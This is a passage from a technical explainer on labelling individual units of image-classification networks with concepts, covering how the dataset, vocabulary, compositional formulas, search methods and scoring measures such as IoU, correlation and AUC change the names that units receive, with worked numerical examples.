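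In the layer before the classifier's output, 123 units passed the cut-off with both collections. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* reports in its main text that 60 of them got very different names, but its appendix gives 69 and lists every unit. Ramaswamy's (2023) slides for the paper give 56%, which also corresponds to 69 of 123, so 69 seems to be correct.

The list of names allows a finer count.

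| Names from the two collections | Units | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The same word | 24 | car and car, snow and snow |
| Related words, which Ramaswamy and colleagues do not count as a change | 30 | plane and airplane, sea and water, runway and airplane |
| Very different words | 69 | pool table and horse, washer and bicycle |

In the middle row, eight units have names that differ only in wording, such as "autobus" and "bus". Broden's synonym rule exists to remove such differences. The names of other units match more loosely, and a stricter reader might count "runway" and "airplane" as a change.

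With Pascal, 40 of the 69 changed names are vehicles or animals, including nine buses and five trains. With ADE, only two are, both of them cars. Seven units are named "pool table" with ADE but get seven different names with Pascal, among them "airplane", "horse" and "food". These units probably don't all detect pool tables in any useful sense.

The 123 units don't include those that pass the cut-off with only one of the collections. Whether those units count as detectors depends on the collection, so the 56% leaves out part of the collection's effect. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested Network Dissection on only one network, and the share could be different in others.

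Explanations of the network's predictions changed similarly. The researchers fitted weighted sums of concepts to reproduce how the network classifies scenes. For hockey arenas, the most important concepts were "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard" with ADE, but "plaything" and "road" with Pascal. This method does not use IoU, so the dependence on the collection is not limited to overlap scores.

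Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a collection that resembles the network's training images. To measure the resemblance, they retrained the network's last layer on each collection to reproduce the original scene predictions. The retrained layer matched those predictions 75.7% of the time on ADE and 63.7% on Pascal, which suggests that ADE is closer to the training images. But ADE also has almost twice as many images to learn from, which could explain some of the difference.

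### Words, images and annotation quality

Switching from ADE to Pascal changes the words on the list, the photographs and the people who drew the masks all at once, and any of these can change a unit's name. The supplement to *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023) gives the scores of both the ADE name and the Pascal name in both collections, which helps to separate these causes for individual units.

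| Unit | Concept | IoU with ADE | IoU with Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 305 | waterfall | **0.057** | 0.000 |
| 305 | mountain | 0.049 | **0.047** |
| 383 | bed | **0.069** | 0.010 |
| 383 | curtain | 0.064 | **0.079** |
| 73 | water | **0.041** | 0.052 |
| 73 | bird | 0.002 | **0.080** |
| 257 | tent | **0.042** | 0.005 |
| 257 | bus | 0.000 | **0.279** |

Unit 305's score for "waterfall" drops to exactly zero with Pascal, probably because Pascal has no such label, so the unit is named after its next-highest-scoring concept instead. Its score for "mountain" is nearly the same in both collections, and nothing suggests that the unit responds to mountains differently in them.

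Both words were available each time unit 383 was named, so a missing label can't explain the change. The photographs are a likely cause. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that bedroom images in Pascal tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room visible, while those in ADE show whole bedrooms. A unit that responds to neatly made beds or hanging fabric would overlap less with the Pascal beds.

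Unit 73 is named "water" with ADE but "bird" with Pascal. Its score for "water" is slightly higher with Pascal, but its score for "bird" is higher still, perhaps because Pascal has more pictures of birds on water. Dogs also differ in frequency, appearing in 12.0% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of those from ADE. The collection also affects the unit mask, because the threshold depends on the images. A collection full of animals raises the threshold of a unit that responds strongly to animals, and weaker responses to furniture may then drop out of its mask.

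The zero for unit 257 is misleading because ADE uses the word "autobus", so "bus" would score zero there even if the unit were active on every bus. But the different wording cannot explain the whole change. The unit's best match in ADE was "tent" at 0.042, so "autobus" scored at most 0.042, compared with 0.279 for "bus" in Pascal. The photographs or the masks must also differ.

These zeros also weaken one of the researchers' checks. They considered whether the 69 units might respond to several concepts, with each collection bringing out a different one, but rejected this because only 7 of the units score above 0.04 for both names within the same collection. However, all nine units that became "bus" score exactly zero for that word with ADE, and the same is true of other Pascal words. The check cannot detect a unit that responds to two concepts if the collection lacks a word for one of them.

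In another experiment, they kept the words the same and changed the image collection. For each of 32 concepts found in both ADE and Pascal, they trained one classifier on each collection to recognise the concept from the activations of the whole layer, then compared the learned weights. The classifiers worked well, but the average cosine similarity between their weights was only about 0.08, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no similarity. So the collection affects the weights even when the word is fixed, but it is hard to say how much, because many different sets of weights can classify equally well. Comparing classifiers trained on two halves of the same collection would show how much similarity to expect when the collection doesn't change.

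None of these results isolates annotation quality. Some annotators outline a bicycle as a solid shape, while others leave out the gaps between the spokes, and a unit for wheels would score differently depending on the outline. Annotators may also skip a chair that is mostly hidden under a table, which would lower the score of a unit that correctly activates there. A stable score doesn't prove that the annotations are good. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, found that many common measures for evaluating unit names give the same score even after massive changes to the concept labels.

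Researchers could test each cause separately. To test the effect of the word list, they would delete or merge entries and keep the same images and masks, which requires no new labelling. To test the effect of the photographs, they would need two sets of images that the same people had labelled with the same list. To test the effect of annotation quality, they would need a second team to relabel the original photographs with the original list.

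### From "dog" to "head" to "fur"

A coarse vocabulary consists mostly of whole objects, large parts and scenes, with few attributes such as colour, edge or shape. A fine vocabulary adds attributes, smaller parts and more specific kinds of thing. A list can be fine in one respect and coarse in another. For example, ADE has separate labels for "swivel chair" and "chair", but Broden has only one word for all shades of green.

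In an invented example, a collection has 100,000 pixels and a unit is active on 500 of them. All 500 lie on fur: 300 on dogs, 100 on cats, and 100 on fur coats and rugs. The unit responds most to long fur, which in these pictures is often around an animal's face, so 240 of the 500 pixels lie on heads. The researchers start with a list of objects, then add parts and finally materials.

| Concept | Added with | Pixels in concept mask | Pixels in both masks | Pixels in either mask | IoU |
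|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | objects | 1,000 | 100 | 1,400 | 0.071 |
| dog | objects | 3,000 | 300 | 3,200 | 0.094 |
| head | parts | 2,000 | 240 | 2,260 | 0.106 |
| fur | materials | 4,000 | 500 | 4,000 | 0.125 |

The unit's name changes from "dog" to "head" and then to "fur", although the network, the images and the unit mask stay the same. Each name has a higher score than the last, but "head" is not a better description than "dog", because "head" covers less than half of the unit's activity and suggests that the unit would respond to a bald man. So a small gain in IoU after adding words to the list is weak evidence that the new name is more accurate.

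Adding the right word to the list may not change the unit's name. If fur covered more than about 4,700 pixels instead of 4,000, its IoU would fall below 0.106 and the unit would keep the name "head", even though every active pixel lies on fur. As with common colours, the concept would cover too large an area relative to the unit mask to score well.

Longer lists also include concepts that the network may not represent. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise Broden's concepts from the features of an ImageNet network, and compared their scores with how well the scene network recognised its own classes. The median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes, where 100% is perfect. They conclude that explanations should only use concepts that are easy to learn. The comparison favours the scenes because the scene network was trained on them with far more images.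 Still, if a classifier can't detect a concept using a whole layer, that concept is unlikely to be a good name for one unit in the layer.

Sometimes a broader name is correct. The unit in the example covers 10% of the dog pixels and 10% of the cat pixels, so it shows no preference for dogs. If the object list had included "animal", with a mask that combines dogs and cats, the IoU would have been 400/4,100, or 0.098, and "animal" would have scored higher than "dog". "Animal" would be a better name, though it still misses the coats and rugs. Zhou and colleagues mention a GoogLeNet unit that is active on both horses and dogs. "Animal" may also be more accurate than "horse" or "dog" for that unit, provided the unit responds to other animals too.

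Massidda and Bacciu, in *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, added broader names of this kind to Broden. They linked its object labels to WordNet, a database that records, for example, that a dog is a canine and a canine is a carnivore. The mask for a broader concept is the union of the masks of the concepts below it, so no one has to label new images. This expanded 672 object labels to 1,177 concepts. In AlexNet, more than half of the concepts that passed the IoU threshold were new, even at low thresholds. But they counted every concept above the threshold, so a unit could match both "dog" and "animal". The result therefore shows that broader names often fit, but not how often they fit better than narrower ones.

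To tell whether a broad name is right, we can compare the unit's responses to the different things the name covers. If the unit responds about equally to dogs, cats, horses and sheep, but not to fur coats, then "animal" is the right name and "dog" is too narrow. If it responds only to dogs, "animal" is true of every active pixel but leaves out that the unit distinguishes dogs from other animals. Similarly, the lamp units from the 2014 study each responded to a particular type of lamp, so "lamp" is a correct name for all of them but doesn't tell them apart.

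## Labels made of several concepts, and concepts spread over several units

"Animal" is a good name for a unit that responds to dogs, cats and horses, but many mixtures have no single word that covers them. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) give the example of a unit that detects dog faces, cat bodies and car windows. They still search for the explanation with the highest IoU, but they allow concepts to be joined with AND, OR and NOT, which adds many more masks to choose from.

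### How the search builds a label

A formula's mask combines the masks of its concepts. The mask for "water OR river" contains the pixels in either concept's mask, the mask for "table AND white" contains the pixels in both, and the mask for "water AND NOT blue" contains the water pixels not labeled "blue". The unit mask is the same as in Network Dissection.

About 1,200 concepts, joined by AND, OR or AND NOT, give roughly 15 billion formulas of up to three concepts, too many to score one by one. Mu and Andreas therefore use beam search, which first scores all single concepts, as Network Dissection does, and keeps the ten best. It then extends each of these with every concept, using each of the three operators, and again keeps the ten best results. It repeats this step until the formulas reach a maximum length. Since each step adds one concept to the end, the search can build "(A OR B) AND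 C" but not "(A AND B) OR (C AND D)".

Mu and Andreas applied the method to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. The average IoU was 0.059 for single concepts and 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts, an increase of 68%. Some of the longer labels are clearly better. Unit 106's single-concept label is "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. Its ten-concept formula also includes baseball fields, tennis courts and volleyball courts, and has an IoU of 0.17. Unit 7's label changes from "vineyard" (0.057) to "vineyard OR orchard OR corn field" (0.127).

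The labels also become more distinct. When each label is a single concept, 15 units are named "pool table", and only 42% of the labels belong to just one unit. That share rises to 97% when a label can combine up to three concepts. Mu and Andreas take this as a sign that the units are specialised, but with billions of formulas available, two units that respond to nearly the same thing would probably get different labels anyway.

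Mu and Andreas also inspected 128 units by hand, along with their ten-concept formulas. They judged that 40 units were polysemantic, meaning that they respond to at least some unrelated things. One of their examples combines badlands, needleleaf forests and slot machines. They found a meaningful pattern in the other 88:

| Kind of pattern | Units | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts with related meanings | 50 | vineyard OR orchard OR corn field |
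| Concepts that look alike but have unrelated meanings | 28 | cradle OR autobus OR fire escape |
| A narrower version of a concept | 10 | (water OR river) AND NOT blue |

Mu and Andreas think the unit for cradles, buses and fire escapes detects vertical rails, which have no label in Broden. Its formula is a list of objects that have such rails. Without looking at the images, we could easily mistake it for a polysemantic unit. Combining concepts therefore only partly makes up for a missing one.

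Allowing longer formulas can also replace a good name with a worse one. Unit 32 is named "red" when only single concepts are allowed, with an IoU of 0.045. With three concepts, its name becomes "fire station OR bullring OR boxing ring", with an IoU of 0.058. Mu and Andreas describe the unit as responding to red things, so "red" is the better name despite its lower score.

### Why extra concepts raise the score

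Suppose a label has an IoU of $J = I/U$, where $I$ is the number of pixels it shares with the unit mask and $U$ the number in either. An OR adds a group of pixels to the label, of which $a$ are active and $b$ are not. The active ones were already in the union, so the new score is

$$\frac{I + a}{U + b}, \quad \text{which is higher than } J \text{ when } \frac{a}{b} > J$$

When a label's IoU $J$ is 0.05, adding a concept with OR raises the score if the concept adds more than one active pixel for every twenty inactive ones, so the unit must cover about 5% of it. The concept can be unrelated to the rest of the label. AND and AND NOT remove pixels from the label, which raises the score if the ratio of active to inactive pixels among those removed is below $J$.

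The green unit from the earlier example shows both effects. It is active on 500 of 100,000 pixels. All 500 are green, and 200 of them lie on grass. Suppose 1,200 of the 2,000 grass pixels are green and the rest are dry or in shadow. Cars cover another 1,500 pixels, of which 800 are green, and the unit is active on 150.

| Label | Pixels in label mask | Pixels in both masks | Pixels in either mask | IoU |
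|---|---|---|---|---|
| green | 8,000 | 500 | 8,000 | 0.063 |
| car | 1,500 | 150 | 1,850 | 0.081 |
| grass | 2,000 | 200 | 2,300 | 0.087 |
| grass OR car | 3,500 | 350 | 3,650 | 0.096 |
| (grass AND green) OR car | 2,700 | 350 | 2,850 | 0.123 |
| grass AND green | 1,200 | 200 | 1,500 | 0.133 |
| (grass OR car) AND green | 2,000 | 350 | 2,150 | 0.163 |

"Green" has the lowest score on its own, but adding it to "grass" raises the IoU from 0.087 to 0.133 because it removes 800 grass pixels that aren't green, and the unit is active on none of them. So a colour that covers too large an area to name a unit by itself can still enter the label by shrinking an object's mask. The combined label is more informative than "grass", though it wrongly suggests that the unit responds only to grass.

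"Grass OR car" also scores higher than "grass", because the unit covers 10% of the car pixels. But the new label is more misleading, because it looks like the label of a polysemantic unit, although the unit responds to one simple thing. Some units that people judge polysemantic from their formulas might be colour or texture units like this one.

The last few concepts often add very little. Going from three concepts to ten raises the IoU of unit 24 from 0.058 to 0.060, and the ten-concept formula includes "microwave" twice. For unit 29 the gain is 0.001.

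Mu and Andreas tested some of their formulas by editing images. A unit labelled "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" contributes strongly to the prediction "swimming hole". When they turned the water blue in a picture of a swimming hole, several networks predicted "grotto" instead. This fits the label, but other units also receive the changed colour, so the unit may not be responsible for the switch. In the tests by Hesse and colleagues, concepts after a NOT affected a unit no more, on average, than random patches did.

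### Labels for lower activations

All these labels describe only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations. La Rosa and colleagues extended the method to the rest. Their program sorts a unit's non-zero activations into five ranges with k-means, an algorithm that groups similar values. It then makes a unit mask for each range and searches for the best formula of up to three concepts. These are the results for the last layer of a ResNet-18, where range 1 contains the lowest activations. "Default labels" are explained below.

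| Range | Average IoU | Share of active pixels on the label | Share of the label's pixels that are active | Units with a default label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 54% | 34% | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 49% | 18% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 33% | 16% | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 25% | 15% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.09 | 22% | 18% | 0% |

The lowest activation range has by far the highest IoU but the least informative labels. These typically combine colours, as in "black OR blue OR grey", or colours and a very common object, as in "black OR blue OR sky". The same few labels recur across many units. La Rosa and colleagues ran the method on untrained networks and found labels of this kind in every range. They conclude that the search returns these default labels when activations are random, and that a unit in such a range either recognises nothing specific or does not respond to the labelled concepts.

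The numbers for range 1 support this. If a unit were active at random on 34% of all pixels, and a label covered 54% of them, the expected IoU would be

$$\frac{0.34 \times 0.54}{0.34 + 0.54 - 0.34 \times 0.54} = 0.26$$

This is almost exactly the measured average. Large concepts tend to score higher against broad masks, and with OR the search can build a concept as large as three common colours combined. An IoU of 0.27 in the lowest range is therefore weaker evidence for a label than an IoU of 0.09 in the highest.

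Default labels seem to be associated with activations near zero rather than with the lowest range itself. La Rosa and colleagues also examined a DenseNet-161 layer that does not replace negative values with zero. Its values near zero fall into the middle range, where 95% of the units had default labels, compared with 5% in the lowest and highest ranges.

Low activations still affect the network's predictions. When the researchers masked the activations in range 1, 9.7% of predictions changed, compared with 13.8% for range 5. The low values may carry information that no formula of three listed concepts can express.

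In the higher ranges, the labels often become more specific as activation increases. Unit 455, for example, is labelled with streets in increasingly specific settings. Other units have unrelated labels across ranges, such as unit 368, whose labels include a windmill, a closet and an amusement park. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units and judged about 85% to be polysemantic across their whole range, though they warn that these judgements are subjective. Mu and Andreas found 31% for the highest activations. Part of the increase is to be expected, since a unit now needs several related labels instead of one to avoid being called polysemantic.

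### Corrections for long labels and whole-image labels

IoU nearly always favours longer formulas, because the search can keep adding concepts that raise it. Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, proposed a second measure to check whether the extra concepts are worthwhile. Detection accuracy is the share of images containing the label in which the unit is active on at least part of it:

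$$\mathrm{DetAcc} = \frac{\text{images where the unit mask overlaps the label mask}}{\text{images that contain the label}}$$

If a unit overlaps with grass in 60 of 100 images that contain grass, its detection accuracy for "grass" is 60%. If it also overlaps with cars in 20 of 100 other images that contain cars, its detection accuracy for "grass OR car" is 80 out of 200, or 40%. When two concepts appear in different images, the detection accuracy for their combination is a weighted average of their separate accuracies, so it can't exceed the higher of the two.

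In ResNet-18, the three-concept formula had a higher IoU than the single concept for 99.8% of the units, but a higher detection accuracy for only 43%. In AlexNet, detection accuracy was higher for 61% of the units. Makinwa and colleagues also compared both measures with how often the network classified images correctly when the unit was active and its label was present. For single concepts, this rate had a correlation across units of 0.58 with detection accuracy and 0.04 with IoU. Units with more reliable labels thus seem to be associated with more correct predictions, though this doesn't show that the labels describe the units correctly.

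Detection accuracy worked better as a stopping rule than as a way to choose labels. When Makinwa and colleagues took the ten formulas with the highest IoU for each unit and picked the one with the highest detection accuracy, 438 of 512 units ended up with a single concept, and the correlation with correct predictions fell. When the search instead added concepts only as long as detection accuracy improved, 245 units kept a single concept.

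Detection accuracy does not solve the problem of scene labels, which cover every pixel of an image. A unit detects "kitchen" if it is active on any pixel of a kitchen photograph, but it detects a kettle only if it is active on the kettle. La Rosa and colleagues later used the term "detection accuracy" for a stricter measure, the share of the label's pixels on which the unit is active. This measure gives lower values for scenes, but also for common colours.

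Scene labels are frequent in practice. In the experiments of La Rosa and colleagues, most single-concept labels were scenes. They describe a variant of IoU that Harth (2022) used to reduce the number of such labels. It subtracts the overlap that would be expected if the unit were active at random locations in the same image:

$$\mathrm{ImRoU} = \frac{\sum_x \Big(|M(x) \cap L(x)| - r\,\frac{|M(x)|\,|L(x)|}{n}\Big)}{\sum_x |M(x) \cup L(x)|}$$

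Here $M(x)$ is the unit mask and $L(x)$ the label mask in image $x$, $n$ is the number of pixels in the image, and $r$ sets the strength of the correction. For example, suppose an image has 100 pixels and a unit is active on 20 of them.

| Label | Pixels in label mask | Pixels in both masks | Expected by chance | IoU | Corrected score with $r = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kettle | 25 | 15 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
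| white | 60 | 20 | 12 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| kitchen | 100 | 20 | 20 | 0.20 | 0 |

A label that covers the whole image always scores zero when $r = 1$, because there is no area outside the label where the unit could be active. This removes accidental scene labels, but also correct ones. A unit that is active in every kitchen and in no other room would still score zero for "kitchen". A smaller $r$ keeps part of the score.

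The correction doesn't give a green unit the right name either. If we treat the 100,000 pixels of the earlier example as one image, chance accounts for 40 of the 500 pixels that the unit shares with "green" and 10 of the 200 that it shares with "grass". The scores fall to 0.058 for "green" and 0.083 for "grass", so the unit still gets the name "grass". Subtracting random overlap leaves the large union in the denominator, which keeps the score for a common colour low.

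### Searching all the formulas

The search could also cause a misleading label. Beam search discards most formulas early, including some that would have scored well after another step. In the table for the green unit, "grass AND green" is the highest-scoring formula of two concepts. If the program kept only that one, it could not reach "(grass OR car) AND green", which has the highest score overall.

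La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, found a way to search all the formulas without scoring each one. Their program uses pixel counts for the separate concepts to calculate the lowest and highest IoU that a formula could have. Suppose a unit is active on 100 pixels, 30 of them on concept A and 20 on concept B. "A OR B" then shares between 30 and 50 pixels with the unit mask, depending on how much the two concepts overlap. "A AND B" shares between 0 and 20, and "A AND NOT B" between 10 and 30.

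The program sets similar limits on the number of inactive pixels in the formula's mask. It then divides the largest possible intersection by the smallest possible union to get the formula's highest possible IoU. If another formula is guaranteed a higher IoU, the program can discard this one without building its mask. It also estimates how much adding concepts could raise the score, so it can discard all the extensions of a formula at once. The counts are exact for pixels with only one label, so the uncertainty comes from pixels with several labels, which are common in Broden because of its colour labels.

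The optimal search guarantees the highest IoU among formulas of up to three different concepts, built from left to right. For ResNet-18 and Broden, it computed the exact IoU of only 47 formulas per unit on average, but it still took about 96 minutes per unit because it estimated limits on the IoU of 128 million formulas. The original beam search took 99 minutes, and a version that uses the new limits took about two.

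For the units where the two searches disagreed, the difference in IoU was small:

| Network | Units for which beam search missed the best formula | Average IoU with beam search | Average IoU with optimal search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

In most of these cases, the optimal formula used different concepts, while in others it only connected the same concepts differently. One label changed from "(table OR sink) AND white", with an IoU of 0.036, to "(white AND table) OR sink", with an IoU of 0.040. Under the new label, the unit responds to sinks of any colour, not just white ones.

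Some of the formulas had the same IoU, including "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room" and "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". No image in the collection shows a ball pit in a dining room, so the two masks are identical. La Rosa and Gilpin prefer the second because the first suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms, which nobody has tested.

Beam search often misses the formula with the highest IoU, but a perfect search would raise the score by only about 5%. A perfect search also can't correct errors that come from IoU itself. For the green unit in the example, it would still rank "(grass OR car) AND green" above "green".

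### Several units for one concept

While compositional explanations describe one unit with several concepts, *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) describes one concept with several units. For each concept, it learns a weight for every unit in a layer. It then adds up the weights of the units that are active at a location, and counts the location as part of the concept if the sum is high enough. A unit's weight is positive if its activity is evidence for the concept and negative if it is evidence against it.

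Suppose dogs cover 1,000 pixels. One unit is active on 300 of them, mostly heads, and another is active on a different 300, mostly bodies. Each unit is also active on 200 pixels without dogs, and these two sets of 200 don't overlap.

| Units | Dog pixels marked | Other pixels marked | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head unit | 300 | 200 | 0.25 |
| Body unit | 300 | 200 | 0.25 |
| Both | 600 | 400 | 0.43 |
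| Both, with a negative weight for a cat unit | 600 | 250 | 0.48 |

In the last row, the cat unit is active on 150 of the wrongly marked pixels and on no dog pixels, so its negative weight removes only mistakes. Network Dissection would score the layer by its best single unit, which has an IoU of 0.25 for "dog", although the layer contains enough information to reach nearly twice that.

Fong and Vedaldi concluded that most concepts need several units and that units often contribute to several concepts. But they also found that few units detect more than ten different concepts, as Mu and Andreas note.

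Combinations score higher partly because they cover more area. The size ceiling limits a single unit's score for a common colour, but sixteen units that each cover a different sixteenth of its area could together reach an IoU of 1. Combinations should therefore improve the scores of large concepts even if each unit responds only to the colour. A fairer comparison would lower the best single unit's threshold so that its mask could be as large as the combination's.

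A low learned weight doesn't show that a unit is unrelated to the concept. If two units are active in nearly the same places, the program can give the weight to either one or divide it between them, with almost the same result. This may be one reason the classifiers that Ramaswamy and colleagues trained on ADE and Pascal had such different weights.

### Several weighted concepts for one unit

Weights can also replace AND and OR in the description of a single unit. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), Oikarinen and Weng describe a unit's activation as a weighted sum of concepts:

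$$\hat{a}(x) = \sum_c w_c\, p_c(x)$$

Here $p_c(x)$ is how strongly concept $c$ is present in image $x$, $w_c$ is its weight, and $\hat{a}(x)$ is the predicted activation. The description is good if it predicts the unit's activation well on new images.

A unit that responds to green might have a weight of 2 for "green" and 0.5 for "grass". If each concept is either fully present or absent, the predicted activation is 2.5 for a green lawn, 2 for a green car and 0.5 for dry grass. These weights describe the unit better than "(grass OR car) AND green" because they show that colour matters most and grass adds a little. They also cover moderate activations without a separate label for each range.

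The weights are only reliable if the concepts don't always appear together in the images. If every green image showed grass and all the grass was green, weights of 2 for green and 0.5 for grass would predict the same activations as 0.5 for green and 2 for grass.

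## Other scores, and what each does with large and small concepts

Researchers have used many scores besides IoU to compare a unit with a concept. These scores differ mainly in how heavily they penalise a concept for its size, so the choice of score can determine whether a unit that is active only on green pixels is named "green" or "grass".

### Definitions

As before, let $m$ be the fraction of all pixels that the unit mask covers, $s$ the fraction that the concept mask covers, and $a$ the fraction of the unit mask that overlaps the concept mask.

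| Score | What it measures | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of the unit mask that lies on the concept | $a$ |
| Recall | Share of the concept that the unit mask covers | $am/s$ |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | $2am/(m+s)$ |
| IoU | Shared pixels divided by pixels in either mask | $am/(m+s-am)$ |
| Lift | Precision divided by the precision expected from a random mask | $a/s$ |
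| Cosine | Shared pixels divided by the geometric mean of the two areas | $a\sqrt{m/s}$ |
| Correlation | Cosine after subtracting the average from each mask | $(a-s)\sqrt{\frac{m}{(1-m)\,s\,(1-s)}}$ |

Two more scores use the activations directly, without a threshold. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen pixel with the concept has a higher activation than a randomly chosen pixel without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5. For a binary mask, AUC equals balanced accuracy.

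AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, combines precision and recall over all thresholds. To compute it, the program lowers the threshold step by step, multiplies the precision at each step by the gain in recall, and adds up the products.

AUC and AUPRC usually change depending on whether we use the unit to detect the concept or the concept to predict where the unit is active. Precision and recall swap names if the concept is the predictor, so two papers may use the same word for different quantities. IoU, F1, lift, cosine and correlation are the same either way.

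F1 looks like an alternative to IoU but ranks labels identically. If $I$ is the number of shared pixels and $U$ the number in either mask, the two areas add up to $U + I$, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2I}{U+I} = \frac{2\,\mathrm{IoU}}{1+\mathrm{IoU}}$$

F1 always rises when IoU rises (an IoU of 0.04 corresponds to an F1 of 0.077), so the concept with the highest IoU also has the highest F1. Concept size therefore affects the choice of name under F1 in exactly the same way as under IoU.

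*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) uses F1 to match labelled classes with the features of sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activations as rarely active features. The paper cautions that F1 does not establish whether a feature represents one coherent concept, and adds an automated rating of the examples that activate each feature most strongly.

### The green unit under each score

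In the earlier example, the unit mask covers 0.5% of all pixels, green covers 8% and grass 2%. The whole mask is green, and 40% of it lies on grass. The last column of the table gives the share of the mask that would have to lie on grass for "grass" to score as high as "green".

| Score | "green" | "grass" | Name | Share on grass for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.40 | green | 100% |
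| IoU divided by its size ceiling | 1.00 | 0.35 | green | 100% |
| AUC of the mask, concept as predictor | 0.962 | 0.691 | green | 94% |
| Cosine | 0.25 | 0.20 | green | 50% |
| AUPRC of the mask, concept as predictor | 0.063 | 0.043 | green | 49% |
| Correlation | 0.24 | 0.19 | green | 49% |
| F1 | 0.118 | 0.160 | grass | 29% |
| IoU | 0.0625 | 0.087 | grass | 29% |
| AUC of the mask, unit as detector | 0.531 | 0.548 | grass | 27% |
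| Recall | 0.0625 | 0.10 | grass | 25% |
| Lift | 12.5 | 20 | grass | 25% |

The formulas explain most of this order. For a given unit, $m$ is the same for every concept, so precision ranks concepts by $a$, cosine by $a/\sqrt{s}$, IoU and F1 by $a/(s+m)$, and recall and lift by $a/s$. Green covers four times as many pixels as grass. To score as high as grass, it needs the same overlap with the unit mask under precision, twice the overlap under cosine, 3.4 times under IoU and four times under lift. It has 2.5 times the overlap, so it scores higher than grass under precision and cosine, and lower under IoU and lift.

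With lift and recall, the two names tie when 25% of the mask lies on grass. If all the grass is green, we would expect the same share in a random sample of green pixels, so even a slight preference for grass would change the name. With correlation and cosine, the names tie at about 50%.

A good score should also label a unit "grass" when it really responds to grass. If 95% of an all-green mask lies on grass, correlation gives 0.47 for "grass" and 0.24 for "green", and cosine gives 0.475 and 0.25. Both scores therefore label this unit "grass" and the original unit "green", as they should.

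Correlation and cosine reduce the penalty on large concepts but don't remove it. The highest possible cosine for a concept larger than the unit mask is $\sqrt{m/s}$, the square root of the size ceiling for IoU. If green covered more than about 12% of the pixels instead of 8%, correlation would also name the original unit "grass", and cosine would do so above 12.5%.

### Full marks for labels that are too broad or too narrow

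Precision has no size penalty at all. A label such as "photograph", which covers every pixel, has a precision of 1 for every unit.

Dividing IoU by its size ceiling to correct for concept size creates the same problem. If the unit mask lies entirely inside the concept, the IoU equals the ceiling and the ratio is 1, however large the concept is, so "photograph" would tie with "green". The ratio is also 1 when the concept lies entirely inside the unit mask, so a concept with a single labelled pixel could tie with both.

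Lift would give "photograph" a score of 1, the same as a random match, so ranking by lift avoids names that are too broad. But lift can overrate rare concepts. If a concept covers only ten of the 100,000 pixels and one of them falls inside the unit mask, the lift is 20, the same as for "grass", because a random mask would contain 0.05 of these pixels on average. The correlation for this concept is only 0.013.

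*Weighted pointwise mutual information*, or WPMI, makes the size penalty adjustable. For each input that activates the unit, it takes the logarithm of the concept's probability on that input and subtracts $\lambda$ times the logarithm of the concept's average probability. The score is the sum of these differences. With $\lambda = 0$ there is no size penalty, and with $\lambda = 1$ the score resembles the logarithm of lift. The researcher must choose $\lambda$, and different values can give the same unit different names.

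### Using all the activations

So far, every score in the example uses only the unit mask, which contains at most a sixteenth of the green pixels. Correlation and AUC can also use the activations below the threshold.

Suppose the unit's activation is 10 on the 500 pixels of the mask, 5 on the other 7,500 green pixels and 0 elsewhere. Suppose also that 1,200 of the 2,000 grass pixels are green. The correlation between the activations and the labels is then 0.97 for "green" and 0.30 for "grass", compared with 0.24 and 0.19 for the mask alone. When the unit's activations are used to detect each concept, AUC is 1.0 for "green" and 0.77 for "grass", whereas "grass" had the higher AUC when we used the mask. The threshold therefore causes much of the problem for this unit.

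If the unit's activation were zero on the other green pixels, these scores would be the same as for the mask. Using the full activations helps only if the unit also responds moderately to those pixels.

Cosine is less suitable for raw activations, because it depends on their average. Adding a constant to every activation makes no functional difference, since the next layer's biases can cancel it, but it makes the activations more similar to a label that is almost always present. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to the activations of units trained to recognise bird attributes, cosine's score for telling correct names from incorrect ones fell from 0.90 to 0.04, while the other scores in their comparison did not change. They recommend correlation instead, since it subtracts the average first.

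### INVERT: ranking concepts by AUC

*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) ranks concepts by AUC, treating the unit as a detector for each concept. Its method, INVERT, reduces each activation map to one number per image, usually the map's average. It requires only labels for whether each image contains a concept, so nobody has to draw masks.

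The AUC is the fraction of pairs in which an image with the concept has a higher activation than an image without it, counting every possible pair. Suppose two images with grass have activations of 7 and 3, and three without grass have activations of 5, 2 and 1. The 7 is higher than all three activations without grass, and the 3 is higher than two of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

AUC is a rescaled Mann–Whitney statistic, a standard measure of whether one group tends to have higher values than another, so INVERT can report a p-value for each name. Bykov and colleagues wanted such a test because the low IoU scores in Network Dissection made them suspect that some names were accidental.

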